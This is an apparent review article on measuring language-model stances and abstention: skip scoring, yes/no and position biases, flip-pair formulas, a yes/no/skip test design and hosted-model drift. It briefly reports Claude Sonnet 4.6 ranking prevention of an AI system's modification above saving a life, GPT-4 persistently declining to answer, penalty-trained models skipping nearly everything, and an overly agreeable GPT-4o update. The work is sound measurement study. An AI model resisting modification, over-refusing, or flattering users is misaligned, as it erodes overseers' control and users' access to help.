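All these percentages depend on what counts as a skip. Moon had a language model grade every reply as correct, wrong or not attempted, and counted the last group as skips. A simple program made a second count by searching the first sentence of each reply for phrases such as "I don't know", "not sure" and "abstain".

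At a threshold of 0.75 without the "I abstain" line, the program and the grader both counted 12.7 percent of replies as skips. The grader counted another 7.7 percent that the program missed. More than a third of the skips the grader counted were therefore replies that didn't begin by declaring a skip.

| Released model | Both methods count a skip | Only the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 55.9% | 14.3% |
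| OLMo 2 | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Tulu 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 skipped almost no questions according to the program, but about 5 percent according to the grader. Some of the disputed replies, including about a quarter of those from OLMo 3, had reached the length limit before giving an answer.

Moon checked 60 replies on which the two methods disagreed, without knowing which model had written them. The grader matched the final labels in 87 percent of these cases, and the program matched them in 10 percent. This is a good reason to trust the grader on whether a reply contains an answer, but it doesn't settle whether a vague or unfinished reply should get the points for a skip. The released OLMo 3 averaged −0.23 points per question under the grader's definition and −0.54 when only a declared skip counted. Most of the difference came from how the two methods classified the same replies.

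Adding the "I abstain" line reduced disagreement between the two methods about whether a reply was a skip to 0.4 percent of cases. But it also raised the skip rate from 20 to 91 percent, so the line itself caused most of the skips counted with it.

### Training with a reward for skipping

If stated points have little effect, developers can train models with real rewards instead. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on difficult competition problems from a collection called MATH. They trained a separate version for each error penalty, using the same scoring as for the logic puzzles. The table shows how each version did on 2,538 other problems, with 16 attempts at each.

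| Penalty in training | Break-even confidence | Correct | Skipped | Wrong | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Training with a penalty of 10 points cut errors from 11.4 to 2.75 percent, but the model skipped 34.4 percent of the problems. A 1-point penalty lowered the error rate by 5 percentage points and the share of correct answers by only 1 percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 points lowered the error rate by another 2.5 percentage points, but it lowered the share of correct answers by 19. The model gave up nearly eight correct answers for every error it avoided, which is still worthwhile when an error loses ten times as many points as a correct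 answer earns.

Heavier penalties can make models skip too often. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 points skipped everything. The model trained with a penalty of 10 skipped 97 percent of the easier puzzles early in training, but later skipped only about 10 percent.

Each of these versions learned a fixed degree of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to adjust its caution to the prompt. For each problem, they drew a random penalty between 0 and 10, stated it in the prompt and applied it in the reward. The model skipped more when the stated penalty was higher, but its skip rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across the separate versions. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the random ones, did slightly better. Even though the stated penalty affected the reward, the model mainly learned a level of caution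 suited to the average penalty.

Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 the rule directly, using examples that showed when to answer and when to skip at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31 percent of the test questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't seen in training. When trained at four thresholds, the model answered more questions at lower thresholds, with 64 percent at 0.3, 27 percent at 0.5 and 5 percent at 0.75.

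This success depended on the wording used in training, because the model had learned to respond to a number in one particular sentence. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions the model answered at 0.75 rose from about 6 to 93 percent. With the same incentive stated as penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points, it answered 39, 40 and 43 percent of the questions, slightly more as the penalty rose.

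Terven and colleagues compared training the answering model with training a separate model to decide which answers to release. They tested Qwen3-14B on trivia questions at two thresholds not used in training. Rewarding the answering model for good skips brought no consistent improvement. The separate selector did better than a threshold applied to the original model's corrected confidence. On TriviaQA, it raised coverage from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and lowered the share of released answers that were wrong from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector still scored lower than skipping every question would have.

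The results may differ from those of Mohamadi and colleagues because Terven and colleagues trained the answering model on only 504 questions in each run. The subject may also matter, since a model can check the steps of a mathematical argument for errors but has little to check when recalling a name. The success on MATH is therefore limited evidence that the same rewards would produce sensible skipping on trivia.

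One training experiment also penalized skips. Mohamadi and colleagues report that Jha and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical multiple-choice questions and MATH, with one point for a correct answer, a loss of one point for an error and between −0.95 and 0.3 points for a skip. At −0.95, answering has a higher expected score if the chance of being right is above 2.5 percent, so almost any guess is better than a skip.

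That penalty for skipping was part of the reward during training, and a model may not react the same way to a penalty it only reads in a prompt. Where Moon, Mohamadi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* stated points in the prompt, skipping was free or earned a reward. Their questions also had several options or open answers, so a blind guess was usually wrong. On a yes or no question, where a guess has even odds, a penalty for skipping would make skipping the better choice even less often. The skip rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would skip under such a penalty.

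## Model tendency or protocol artefact

Moon's small models skipped 91 percent of trivia questions when the prompt named "I abstain" as a reply and 20 percent when it didn't. A tendency is a disposition that a model shows across different formats of the same question. A protocol artefact is a feature of the recorded answers that comes from the test's format or readout and disappears when the tester changes these. By these definitions, the 91 percent skip rate isn't a tendency towards caution, because removing one line from the prompt stopped most of the skipping.

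Whether a pattern of answers is an artefact or a tendency can depend on how it is described. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning, it leaned strongly towards "no" whether a question asked if it approved of an action or opposed it, but this lean largely disappeared when letters replaced "yes" and "no". Its apparent opposition to these actions is therefore an artefact, but it does have a narrow tendency to answer "no" to yes or no questions about moral dilemmas. Researchers who claim a tendency have to state which formats it covers.

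### Four invented models

Suppose a tester asks four models about banning private cars from city centres. The tester asks two questions that allow only yes or no, "Should cities ban private cars from their centres?" and "Should cities allow private cars in their centres?" The tester also asks the models to choose between two statements, one for the ban and one for allowing cars, labelled A and B and shown in both orders. Finally, the tester repeats the question about a ban with "skip" as a third answer, once without comment and once with a note that taking a side is welcome.

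| Invented model, percent of runs | Yes to "ban?" | Yes to "allow?" | Picks the ban, printed first | Picks the ban, printed second | Skips, no comment | Skips, side welcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 50 | 50 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Settled | 98 | 2 | 98 | 97 | 1 | 1 |
| Treats "skip" as the polite reply | 85 | 15 | 86 | 84 | 90 | 5 |

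With the model that always says no, a tester who asked only about a ban would report unanimous opposition to it, and one who asked only about allowing cars would report unanimous support for a ban. When the model has to choose between statements, it shows a fairly clear stance in favour of a ban, which its constant "no" had hidden. Some real models behave almost this mechanically. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 chat models a personality questionnaire with 300 statements, many of them opposite in meaning. Five of the models, all open and mostly small, answered every statement with the same number.

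The indifferent model would seem to strongly favour a ban if the tester always printed the statement supporting it first. This apparent support is an artefact, because it disappears when the order changes. The model's actual tendency is to have no preference, since its answers split evenly between the two sides in every balanced pair of formats.

The settled model gives the same verdict in every format. The last model also has a stable stance. It supports a ban about 85 percent of the time whenever it has to choose, so its 90 percent skip rate is poor evidence that it lacks a view. Skipping could still be a tendency of the model if it skips whenever a prompt offers the option without comment.

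### The argument from inconsistency

Inconsistent answers often lead people to conclude that a model has no view. Their argument has three premises:

1. Two forms of a question mean the same.
2. The model answers them differently.
3. A respondent with a view would answer both forms in line with it.

The model therefore has no view on the question. Some people go further and conclude that it has no views at all.

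Question forms that look equivalent often aren't. Even with the two questions about cars, someone who wants drivers to pay a fee to enter the centre could reasonably answer no to both "ban" and "allow".

Recorded answers may also differ more than the answers a model would give freely. In their multilingual study of moral stories, Huang and colleagues changed a term in the question, for example from "support" to "oppose". The models' judgment differed in 27 percent of cases when they chose between labels, but in only 8 percent when they wrote a sentence.

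The third premise fails when a view is weak. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked models to choose between economic options and measured the strength of their preferences in log-odds, after correcting for position. The average was 6.1 when one option was better in every respect, 4.2 when each option had some advantage and 1.8 when the options were meant to be equally good. If printed order adds 2 to the log-odds of the first option, a preference of 1.8 for the second option becomes a preference of 0.2 for the first, while a preference of 6.1 shrinks to 4.1. The model has a preference in both cases, but its answers become inconsistent when the options are swapped only in the first case.

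The broader conclusion doesn't follow, because a model that contradicts itself on close calls can still be consistent elsewhere. In the same results, the models never chose by position in the 1,260 pairs of prompts where one option was clearly better.

But consistent answers don't prove that a model has a robust view either. When one option was clearly better, position still affected the models' probabilities, although the choice was too easy for this to change the answer. Bias can also produce consistency. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 questionnaires and tasks using Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely a group's answers to different items are related, with a maximum of 1. When agreeing indicated more of the trait on all or nearly all items, the models scored 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced questionnaires, they scored around zero. A psychologist who saw only the high scores would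 normally take them as evidence of a stable trait.

### Indifference and position effects

In a balanced test, a model that always picks the first option chooses each option half of the time, and so does a model that picks at random. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports this problem for eight questions of taste, such as the best name for a café. Claude Opus had a nearly even average, which could mean indifference or a fixed preference for one position. The separate results for each order can distinguish these two explanations.

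Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, gave models a way to express indifference directly. The questions cover disputes among people with similar politics, such as whether to keep nuclear power stations. Models reply on a five-point scale from strong support for one stance to strong support for the other, with indifference in the middle. Comparing replies with the stances printed in each order separates the possible explanations. In this illustration, 1 means strong support for the stance printed first and 5 for the one printed second.

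| Reply with "keep nuclear power" first | Reply with "keep nuclear power" second | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Favours nuclear power both times |
| 3 | 3 | Declares indifference both times |
| 2 | 2 | Favours whichever stance comes first |
| 2 | 3 | Weak support, a weak order effect or chance |

Nikolaev found that large and small models rarely declared neutrality and were often incoherent. On the issues where they took a stance, they agreed closely with each other.

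Nikolaev's models rarely used the neutral option, which counts against one explanation of order effects. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models have learned to pick a fixed position to express indifference when a forced choice leaves no other way. If so, they should have chosen a neutral option when they were offered one. The paper's evidence is that a utility model, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly the language model prefers it, fits the choices much better after averaging over both orders. But averaging would also improve the fit if position were just an unwanted influence that cancels out.

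A fixed position effect can hide a real preference. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, give an example in which option a is worth 5 to a model, option b is worth 5.1 and the first position adds 0.2. Without randomness, the model always picks whichever option comes first, so it seems indifferent between them. If a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the value of the first option, the model picks a in 62.5 percent of runs when a comes first, and b in 87.5 percent when b comes first. Averaged over both orders, it picks b 62.5 percent of the time, which reveals the slight preference.

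Yin and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B by having them choose wall colours for a child's room from four quality tiers. At temperature 0, each model picked the same position at least 98 percent of the time in every tier. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and tier showed a statistically significant preference for one colour, while chance alone would produce about one such preference. These are small, older models, but the result shows that a model that chooses by position may still prefer some options over others.

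### Survey answers as products of the format

Some researchers hold that a model's survey answers mostly reflect the survey's format. Much of the early evidence comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They put 25 questions from a large US census survey to 43 models, including GPT-2, GPT-4 and several Llama models, and read the answers from first-token probabilities. The models tended to choose the option labelled A. After the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly on every question, even the one asking whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer no.

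Models tuned to follow instructions gave less even answers, but these still didn't resemble the population's. Even GPT-4, which came closest, gave answers nearer to the census results than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the evenness of models' answers to explain earlier reports that models represent some social groups better than others. A model with evenly spread answers will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever that group believes.

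A language model has no sex and can't give birth, so an even spread of answers to questions about sex or childbirth isn't a failure to express a view. This objection has limited force, because in several large opinion surveys a model's similarity to a group also depended on how evenly the group's answers were spread. A more serious weakness is that the model's answers were read from first-token probabilities, which Ahnert and colleagues later found to be much more sensitive to the option list than written answers were.

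Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied models' written answers to the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire with 62 propositions and four degrees of agreement or disagreement but no neutral option. When the prompt didn't tell them to choose an option, four of the ten models gave no valid answers, and the other six gave valid answers to at most 76 percent of the propositions. In 95 of a sample of 100 invalid replies, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion. Both versions of GPT-4 continued to avoid choosing even when the prompt said that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die.

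The researchers then put the propositions to Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 in ten slightly different wordings, such as asking for a "view" instead of "thoughts". Mistral contradicted itself on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. When the researchers removed the answer options and asked for a text that took a clear stance, such as a blog post, the majority verdict changed on 23 propositions for Mistral and 19 for GPT-3.5.

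All of those changes went from agreement to disagreement. Röttger and colleagues describe the overall shift as a move towards more right-leaning and libertarian answers, but a general lean towards agreeing in the multiple-choice format, or towards disagreeing in free text, could produce the same result without any change in political position. In a sample of 200 free-text replies, 79 percent disagreed with the proposition. Other findings suggest some stability, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass in all ten wordings and many individual answers never changed. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models fell between having one stable character and having many, and thought that later models might be more stable.

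Meyer and colleagues' 2026 study, which includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, partly bears this out. Their method extends the flip pair to rating scales. If f is a model's average reply to statements that express a trait, r its average reply to statements that express the opposite, and m the midpoint of the scale, then

trait = m + (f − r) / 2

bias = (f + r) / 2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4 on both kinds of statement has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1. A model that averages 4 on the first kind and 2 on the second has a trait score of 4 and no bias.

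Bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the systematic differences between models on five personality traits, compared with 9 to 16 percent of those between people. Across personality and risk measures, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.09 for the average person. The more capable models were therefore less biased, but their profiles still depended considerably on which statements the researchers used.

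These percentages describe differences between models, so they leave out views that all models share. Such views may be common, since eight models were unanimous on 53 of 119 positions in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026). On the personality questionnaire, most models scored close to the neutral midpoint, so they probably don't share a strong personality that the percentages leave out. But many of the statements, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a chatbot, and Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models lack dispositions. Their results are strong evidence against comparing models by their scores on human personality tests, but much weaker evidence about whether a model has a stance on a particular policy.

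### Agreement between methods

The opposing position is that stable stances appear once researchers use several methods and cancel out the known biases. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, for example, ratings, balanced yes or no questions and free text rank the dilemmas similarly. This is hard to explain if the format determines the answers, because a bias towards the word "no" can't affect a reply that contains neither "yes" nor "no".

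*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked models how much tax they would pay in nine scenarios, using methods that economists developed for surveys of people. Different statistical techniques gave similar results, but this was a weak test because they all used the same answers. The results agreed less well when the models named a maximum amount instead of voting on a proposed tax. When the models could reason before naming an amount, Claude Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as high and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high. A model's ranking of options may therefore be more stable than the strength of its preferences.

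Another way to choose between formats is to compare a model's answers with known results, but a format can do better on one measure and worse on another. For example, if five of ten people answer yes and five answer no, one prompt might lead a model to predict five of each but get only six people right. A second might lead it to predict eight yeses and two noes and get seven right. The second prompt predicts individuals more accurately, but it turns an even split into a large majority for yes.

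Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines, based on details such as age, education and party. One question was about how much confidence they had in the federal government's oversight of vaccine safety. For this question, rewriting the prompt as a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual answers by 0.078, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it also moved the model's overall distribution further from the real one, by 0.038 steps on the three-point answer scale. The same rewrite moved the distributions of GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash closer to the real one, by 0.074 and 0.088 steps.

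Claude's distribution worsened only slightly, from a distance of about 0.37, but it did so under all three formal wordings that Huang and Lee tried, and the difference from the other two models was statistically significant. Whether the formal prompt was better or worse in general depends on whether individual predictions or overall shares matter more.

The study also suggests why Nikolaev's models rarely gave neutral answers. When asked whether vaccines are safe, 26 percent of the respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, but the three models predicted this reply for only 0 to 5 percent of them. The models seem to underpredict the absence of an opinion rather than middle answers in general, since they predicted the middle answer too often on the question about oversight, where it meant moderate confidence. It is less certain that models also do this when they answer for themselves, because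 Huang and Lee tested only predictions about other people.

### Reactions to format as dispositions

A third view is that the reaction to a format is itself a disposition. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias was stable in direction and size within a type of questionnaire, which random error wouldn't be. The bias also matters wherever a product uses the same format. If a website asks a model "Does this post break the rules?" and accepts only yes or no, a bias towards "no" will let some harmful posts through. A balanced test would cancel this bias to reveal the model's judgment, but the website's users would still see those posts.

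*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) extends this position from answer formats to the task in which a question is asked. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either with no stated task or while preparing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Some choices compared 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, 37 percent of the comparisons between tasks showed a statistically significant difference. The figure was 10 percent for paraphrased prompts and 5 percent, about the rate expected by chance, for changes in temperature.

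Other choices compared outcomes such as saving a life, receiving money or preventing changes to an AI system's values. The broad rankings barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the finer trade-offs varied. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was preparing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI system's modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when preparing the video script and for none in the other three conditions.

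Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of stances, one for each context, and that a prompt without a stated task is just another context. This conclusion fits their results for fine trade-offs better than a single fixed set of values does. It is less convincing for the broad rankings, which were nearly the same in every context and so meet the definition of a tendency.

The conclusion also depends on whether the tasks measure the same thing. A request for a Reddit post may lead a model to predict what Reddit users would write, and a different answer there would not contradict its answers elsewhere. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. The distinction makes no difference to readers of the finished posts, but it matters for predicting the model's answers in untested contexts.

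## Designing a yes, no and skip test

One test can measure most of these effects if the tester asks about every proposition in every format. The design below uses 100 proposed bans, such as a ban on private cars in city centres. The tester asks about each ban with two verbs, two printed orders of "yes" and "no", and three skip conditions, which makes 12 prompts per ban. Running each prompt ten times takes 12,000 calls in total.

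### Twelve prompts for each proposition

The simplest prompt reads: "Do you support a ban on private cars in city centres? Answer with one word: yes or no. Yes and no score 0 points." Other prompts replace "support" with "oppose", or "yes or no" with "no or yes". In the unpenalized skip condition, the permitted answers are "yes, no or skip", and the prompt adds: "Skip means that you give neither answer. Skip scores 0 points." In the penalized skip condition, the last sentence becomes "Skip scores −1 point." Every prompt includes point values, so the two skip conditions differ only in the score for skipping.

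| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| "Support" with "oppose" | Stance, and any lean towards "yes" or "no" |
| "Yes or no" with "no or yes" | Position effect |
| No skip with free skip | What changes when the model may skip |
| Free skip with costly skip | Effect of the stated cost |
| Repeated runs of one prompt | Variation between runs |

Each comparison averages over the features it doesn't involve. The stance and bias formulas for flip pairs apply separately within each skip condition and use only the runs with a yes or no answer.

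The 12 prompts can't show whether a lean towards "no" comes from the word itself or from the act of rejecting, or whether models choose the skip option because of its name or its position. Each of these questions needs extra prompts, but two runs per prompt are enough.

| Extra question | Extra prompts per proposition | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| Does the lean follow the word or the verdict? | 8: letters for yes and no, in both assignments, with both verbs and orders | 1,600 |
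| Does the position of "skip" matter? | 8: "skip" first or in the middle, with both verbs and orders | 1,600 |
| Does the name of the skip option matter? | 8: "pass" or "C", with the same definition as "skip" | 1,600 |
| Do the points matter, or only the pressure to answer? | 4: a free skip plus "Please avoid skipping" | 800 |

Testing equivalent scoring rules requires factual statements. The tester can use 200 difficult ones, half of them true, under six rules that each give 1 point for a correct answer. Three of the rules have a threshold of 0.75. The first deducts 3 points for an error and gives 0 for a skip, the second gives 0 for an error and 0.75 for a skip, and the third deducts 7 for an error and 1 for a skip. The other three follow the same pattern at a threshold of 0.9. The first deducts 9 for an error, the second gives 0.9 for a skip, and the third deducts 19 for an error and 1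 for a skip. Both thresholds are above one half, so skipping can score better on average than answering, even with two options. With both printed orders and two runs, this part takes 4,800 calls.

Comparing rules with the same threshold measures the effect of their wording, and comparing the two thresholds measures the effect of the incentive.

### Control items

Control items have either a known best answer or no best answer, and are tested with the same prompts as the bans. Twenty true statements, 20 false ones, 20 unanswerable questions and 20 arbitrary choices are enough for a first test. An arbitrary choice has no opposite question, so it needs only half of the prompts. With two runs each, the controls add 1,680 calls.

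| Control | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Known statement | Is it true (or false) that Paris is in France? | Errors suggest a faulty parser or a misread question. Skips suggest that the label attracts answers. |
| Unanswerable question | Did an even (or odd) number of people sneeze in Lisbon on 3 March 1911? | A surplus of "no" without a skip option is a format effect. Few free skips suggest reluctance to skip. |
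| Arbitrary choice | Reply yes or no. Nothing depends on which you choose. | An uneven split reveals pulls towards a word or position. |

Unlike "support" and "oppose", "even" and "odd" are strict opposites, so two noes to the sneezing question can't both be right.

The controls are most useful together. A model that skips the sneezing question but answers the one about Paris is using the skip option selectively. If it skips both, we can infer little from its skips on the bans about whether it has a view. If it skips neither, a low skip rate on the bans is weak evidence of settled opinions. If it still skips the sneezing question when a skip loses a point, points alone don't determine its choice.

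Arbitrary choices need care because models strongly favor some words over others that seem equally good. Alonso (2026), in *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, had 42 models choose between 30 pairs of ordinary words. They chose "sweet" over "bitter" in 90.6 percent of replies and "quiet" over "loud" in 87.1 percent. Alonso balanced the order of the words in each pair, and the models still chose the first word 67.5 percent of the time. An uneven split between "yes" and "no" on arbitrary items is therefore evidence of a bias toward one answer only in that setting, and the bias may differ in size on questions about policy.

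### Why more propositions help more than more runs

The yes share under one prompt depends on which propositions the tester chose and on chance in each run. With n propositions and k runs of each,

standard error = √(B² / n + W² / (n × k))

where B is the spread (standard deviation) of the underlying yes shares between propositions and W is the typical spread between runs of one proposition. The table uses B = 0.4 and W = 0.3. Their squares add up to 0.25, the total variance of yes or no answers when half of them are yes.

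| Propositions | Runs of each | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.041 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.016 |

With 100 propositions and ten runs, the first term under the root is 0.0016 and the second is only 0.00009. Doubling the number of runs halves only the second term, so it barely reduces the standard error, which would still be 0.040 with unlimited runs. Doubling the number of propositions halves both terms.

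A tester with enough good propositions should therefore use 500 of them with two runs each. This also takes 12,000 calls across the 12 prompts, and it lowers the standard error for each prompt to 0.020. Ten runs make sense if good propositions are scarce or if the tester wants to find the ones on which the model's answers vary between runs. Ten runs are still too few to support firm claims about a single ban, because the margin of error for one prompt is about plus or minus 31 percentage points when the model's answers are evenly split.

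In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found the same pattern on a general-knowledge exam. Repeating every call three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used the same number of calls for new questions first and new wordings second.

Treating all 1,000 replies to one prompt as independent would give a naive standard error of 0.016, which is 2.6 times too small. The size of this mistake depends on the share of variance that lies between items, which is 64 percent in the example. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured shares of 59 to 95 percent in tests of computer code. At 95 percent, the true standard error for ten runs would be 3.1 times the naive one. This agrees with *evalci* (2026), which reports a ratio of more than three in some evaluations.

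All of this assumes that the 100 bans are a sample from a larger set of possible bans. If they are the only ones of interest, the first term disappears and the standard error falls to about 0.009. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the general case, in which the term for variance between items shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the full list. The tester should state whether the error bar applies to the larger set or only to the 100 bans.

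Lowering the temperature would also make the runs agree more, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing it for this purpose. A lower temperature changes the distribution of answers, so the smaller error bar would measure the uncertainty of a different quantity.

### Several wordings in place of identical runs

Adding propositions can't remove the error that comes from using a single wording of the question. Suppose reasonable rewordings typically shift the overall yes share by 0.05. This adds 0.05² to the variance, so the standard error with 100 propositions and ten runs rises from 0.041 to 0.065. Using five wordings with two runs of each takes the same number of calls and reduces the standard error to 0.047. Messing found in simulations that ordinary 95 percent intervals contain the true value less often as the number of items grows, because the intervals shrink while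 the error from the wording stays the same.

Repeated runs may add even less than these figures suggest. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that in the median configuration, randomness between runs accounted for only 9.8 percent of the variation in ratings across question forms, with the rest due to differences between the forms.

Messing recommends a small pilot that tests combinations of the factors likely to vary in use, then a main test that averages over the ones that matter. The wordings must share the same task, answer format and reasoning setting. "Do you favour a ban?" is a suitable variant of "Do you support a ban?", but a version with a different skip option is a separate condition. The report should give the result for each wording as well as the average, since an average of 50 percent could come from one wording that gives 30 percent and another that gives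 70.

If a language model is used as a judge to classify free replies, the choice of judge may matter more than the wording of the prompt. In Messing's safety example, differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, and prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5 percent. In that example, adding two judges would improve the estimate more than adding prompt wordings.

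### From replies to estimates

The first step is to sort every call into one category: yes, no, explicit skip, refusal, unclear reply, unreadable reply or failed call. Only explicit skips count as skips in the main analysis. A table of the other categories for each prompt shows whether missing answers cluster in one format, which could create a false difference between formats.

The tester then calculates each effect separately for each proposition. For example, the effect of a penalty for skipping is the skip share with the penalty minus the skip share without it. This pairing removes differences between propositions that are the same in both conditions. Suppose the yes share under each of two prompts has a standard error of 0.041. Treating the two as independent samples of propositions would give a standard error of 0.058 for the difference. If the differences for 100 individual propositions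 have a standard deviation of 0.2, the paired standard error is 0.2 / √100 = 0.02.

Resampling by item, known as a clustered bootstrap, gives a confidence interval without a formula. A program draws 100 propositions at random from the list, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the answers to each proposition together. It recalculates the average effect, repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote six paraphrases of each question and also resampled whole questions, because answers to paraphrases of the same question are not independent.

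A model with three outcomes can estimate the effects together. One version first predicts whether the reply is a skip, using the prompts that allow one, and then whether an answer is yes or no:

log odds of a skip = w_i + γc

log odds of yes, given an answer = β + u_i v + κo + δa

Here c is 1 when a skip loses a point and 0 when it carries no penalty, and a is 1 when the prompt allows a skip. The verb v is +1 for "support" and −1 for "oppose", and the order o is +1 when "yes" comes first and −1 when "no" does. For each proposition i, w_i is how readily the model skips it and u_i is the model's stance on it. γ is the effect of the penalty, β is the lean towards yes, κ is the position effect, and δ is the change in the lean when the prompt allows a skip.

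Keeping the two steps separate distinguishes a rise in skipping from a change in the balance between yes and no. But δ still needs careful interpretation, because runs that end in an answer may differ from runs that end in a skip.

### A worked example

The following results are invented. Each cell gives the percentages of yes, no and skip in about 1,000 readable replies.

| Question and order | No skip option | Free skip | Costly skip |
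|---|---|---|---|
| Support? Yes first | 42 / 58 / – | 36 / 24 / 40 | 41 / 53 / 6 |
| Support? No first | 50 / 50 / – | 40 / 20 / 40 | 48 / 46 / 6 |
| Oppose? Yes first | 18 / 82 / – | 14 / 46 / 40 | 17 / 77 / 6 |
| Oppose? No first | 26 / 74 / – | 18 / 42 / 40 | 24 / 70 / 6 |

Without a skip option, the stance is 0.42 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.24 with yes first and 0.50 + 0.74 − 1 = 0.24 with no first, which corresponds to 62 percent support for the bans. The biases are −0.40 and −0.24, so the word effect is −0.32 and the position effect is −0.08. If the word effect has a standard deviation of 0.35 across propositions, its 95 percent interval runs from −0.39 to −0.25.

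In the extra prompts with letters, the model affirms 49 percent of the time, so it has almost no lean towards rejection itself. The surplus of noes therefore seems to come mainly from the word "no".

The free skip removes far more noes than yeses. If no answer changed sides, 132 of every 160 skips replaced a "no" and the other 28 a "yes". Among the remaining answers, the word effect is only −0.10 and support is 68 percent. The lean towards "no" was thus concentrated in runs where the model would have skipped if given the option.

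When the test deducts a point for each skip, the skip rate falls from 40 to 6 percent. If we again assume that no answer changed sides, 114 of every 136 regained answers are noes. Because the model says no to both verbs, the regained answers nearly cancel out, with 72 favouring a ban and 64 opposing one. The penalty therefore raises coverage but adds little information about the model's stance.

When skipping has no penalty, the model skips 2 percent of the known statements and 93 percent of the unanswerable questions, so it doesn't skip indiscriminately. Adding "Please avoid skipping" lowers the skip rate on the bans to 9 percent, compared with 6 percent with the points. The interval for this difference is −1 to 7 percentage points, so there is no clear evidence that the points reduce skipping more than a plain request does.

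The 12,000 main calls also include 150 refusals and 60 unreadable replies. If these are spread evenly over the prompts, they can change each share by less than 2 points. The tester can conclude that the model favours these bans more often than not, that the forced format adds many noes, and that the model replaces most of its skips with a yes or no when asked for an answer. The results don't show whether the model lacked a view when it skipped or preferred not to state one. A prompt that welcomes taking a side could help settle this.

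### Changes in hosted models

A company that hosts a model can change it during a test. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, and users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. A test of yes-bias run that week could have mixed answers from two versions.

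A dated model name doesn't guarantee a fixed system. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded the code that identified the system behind each reply. Each name, including the dated ones, returned between 37 and 223 different codes. This is strong evidence that the serving setup changed, but the codes don't show whether the answers changed too.

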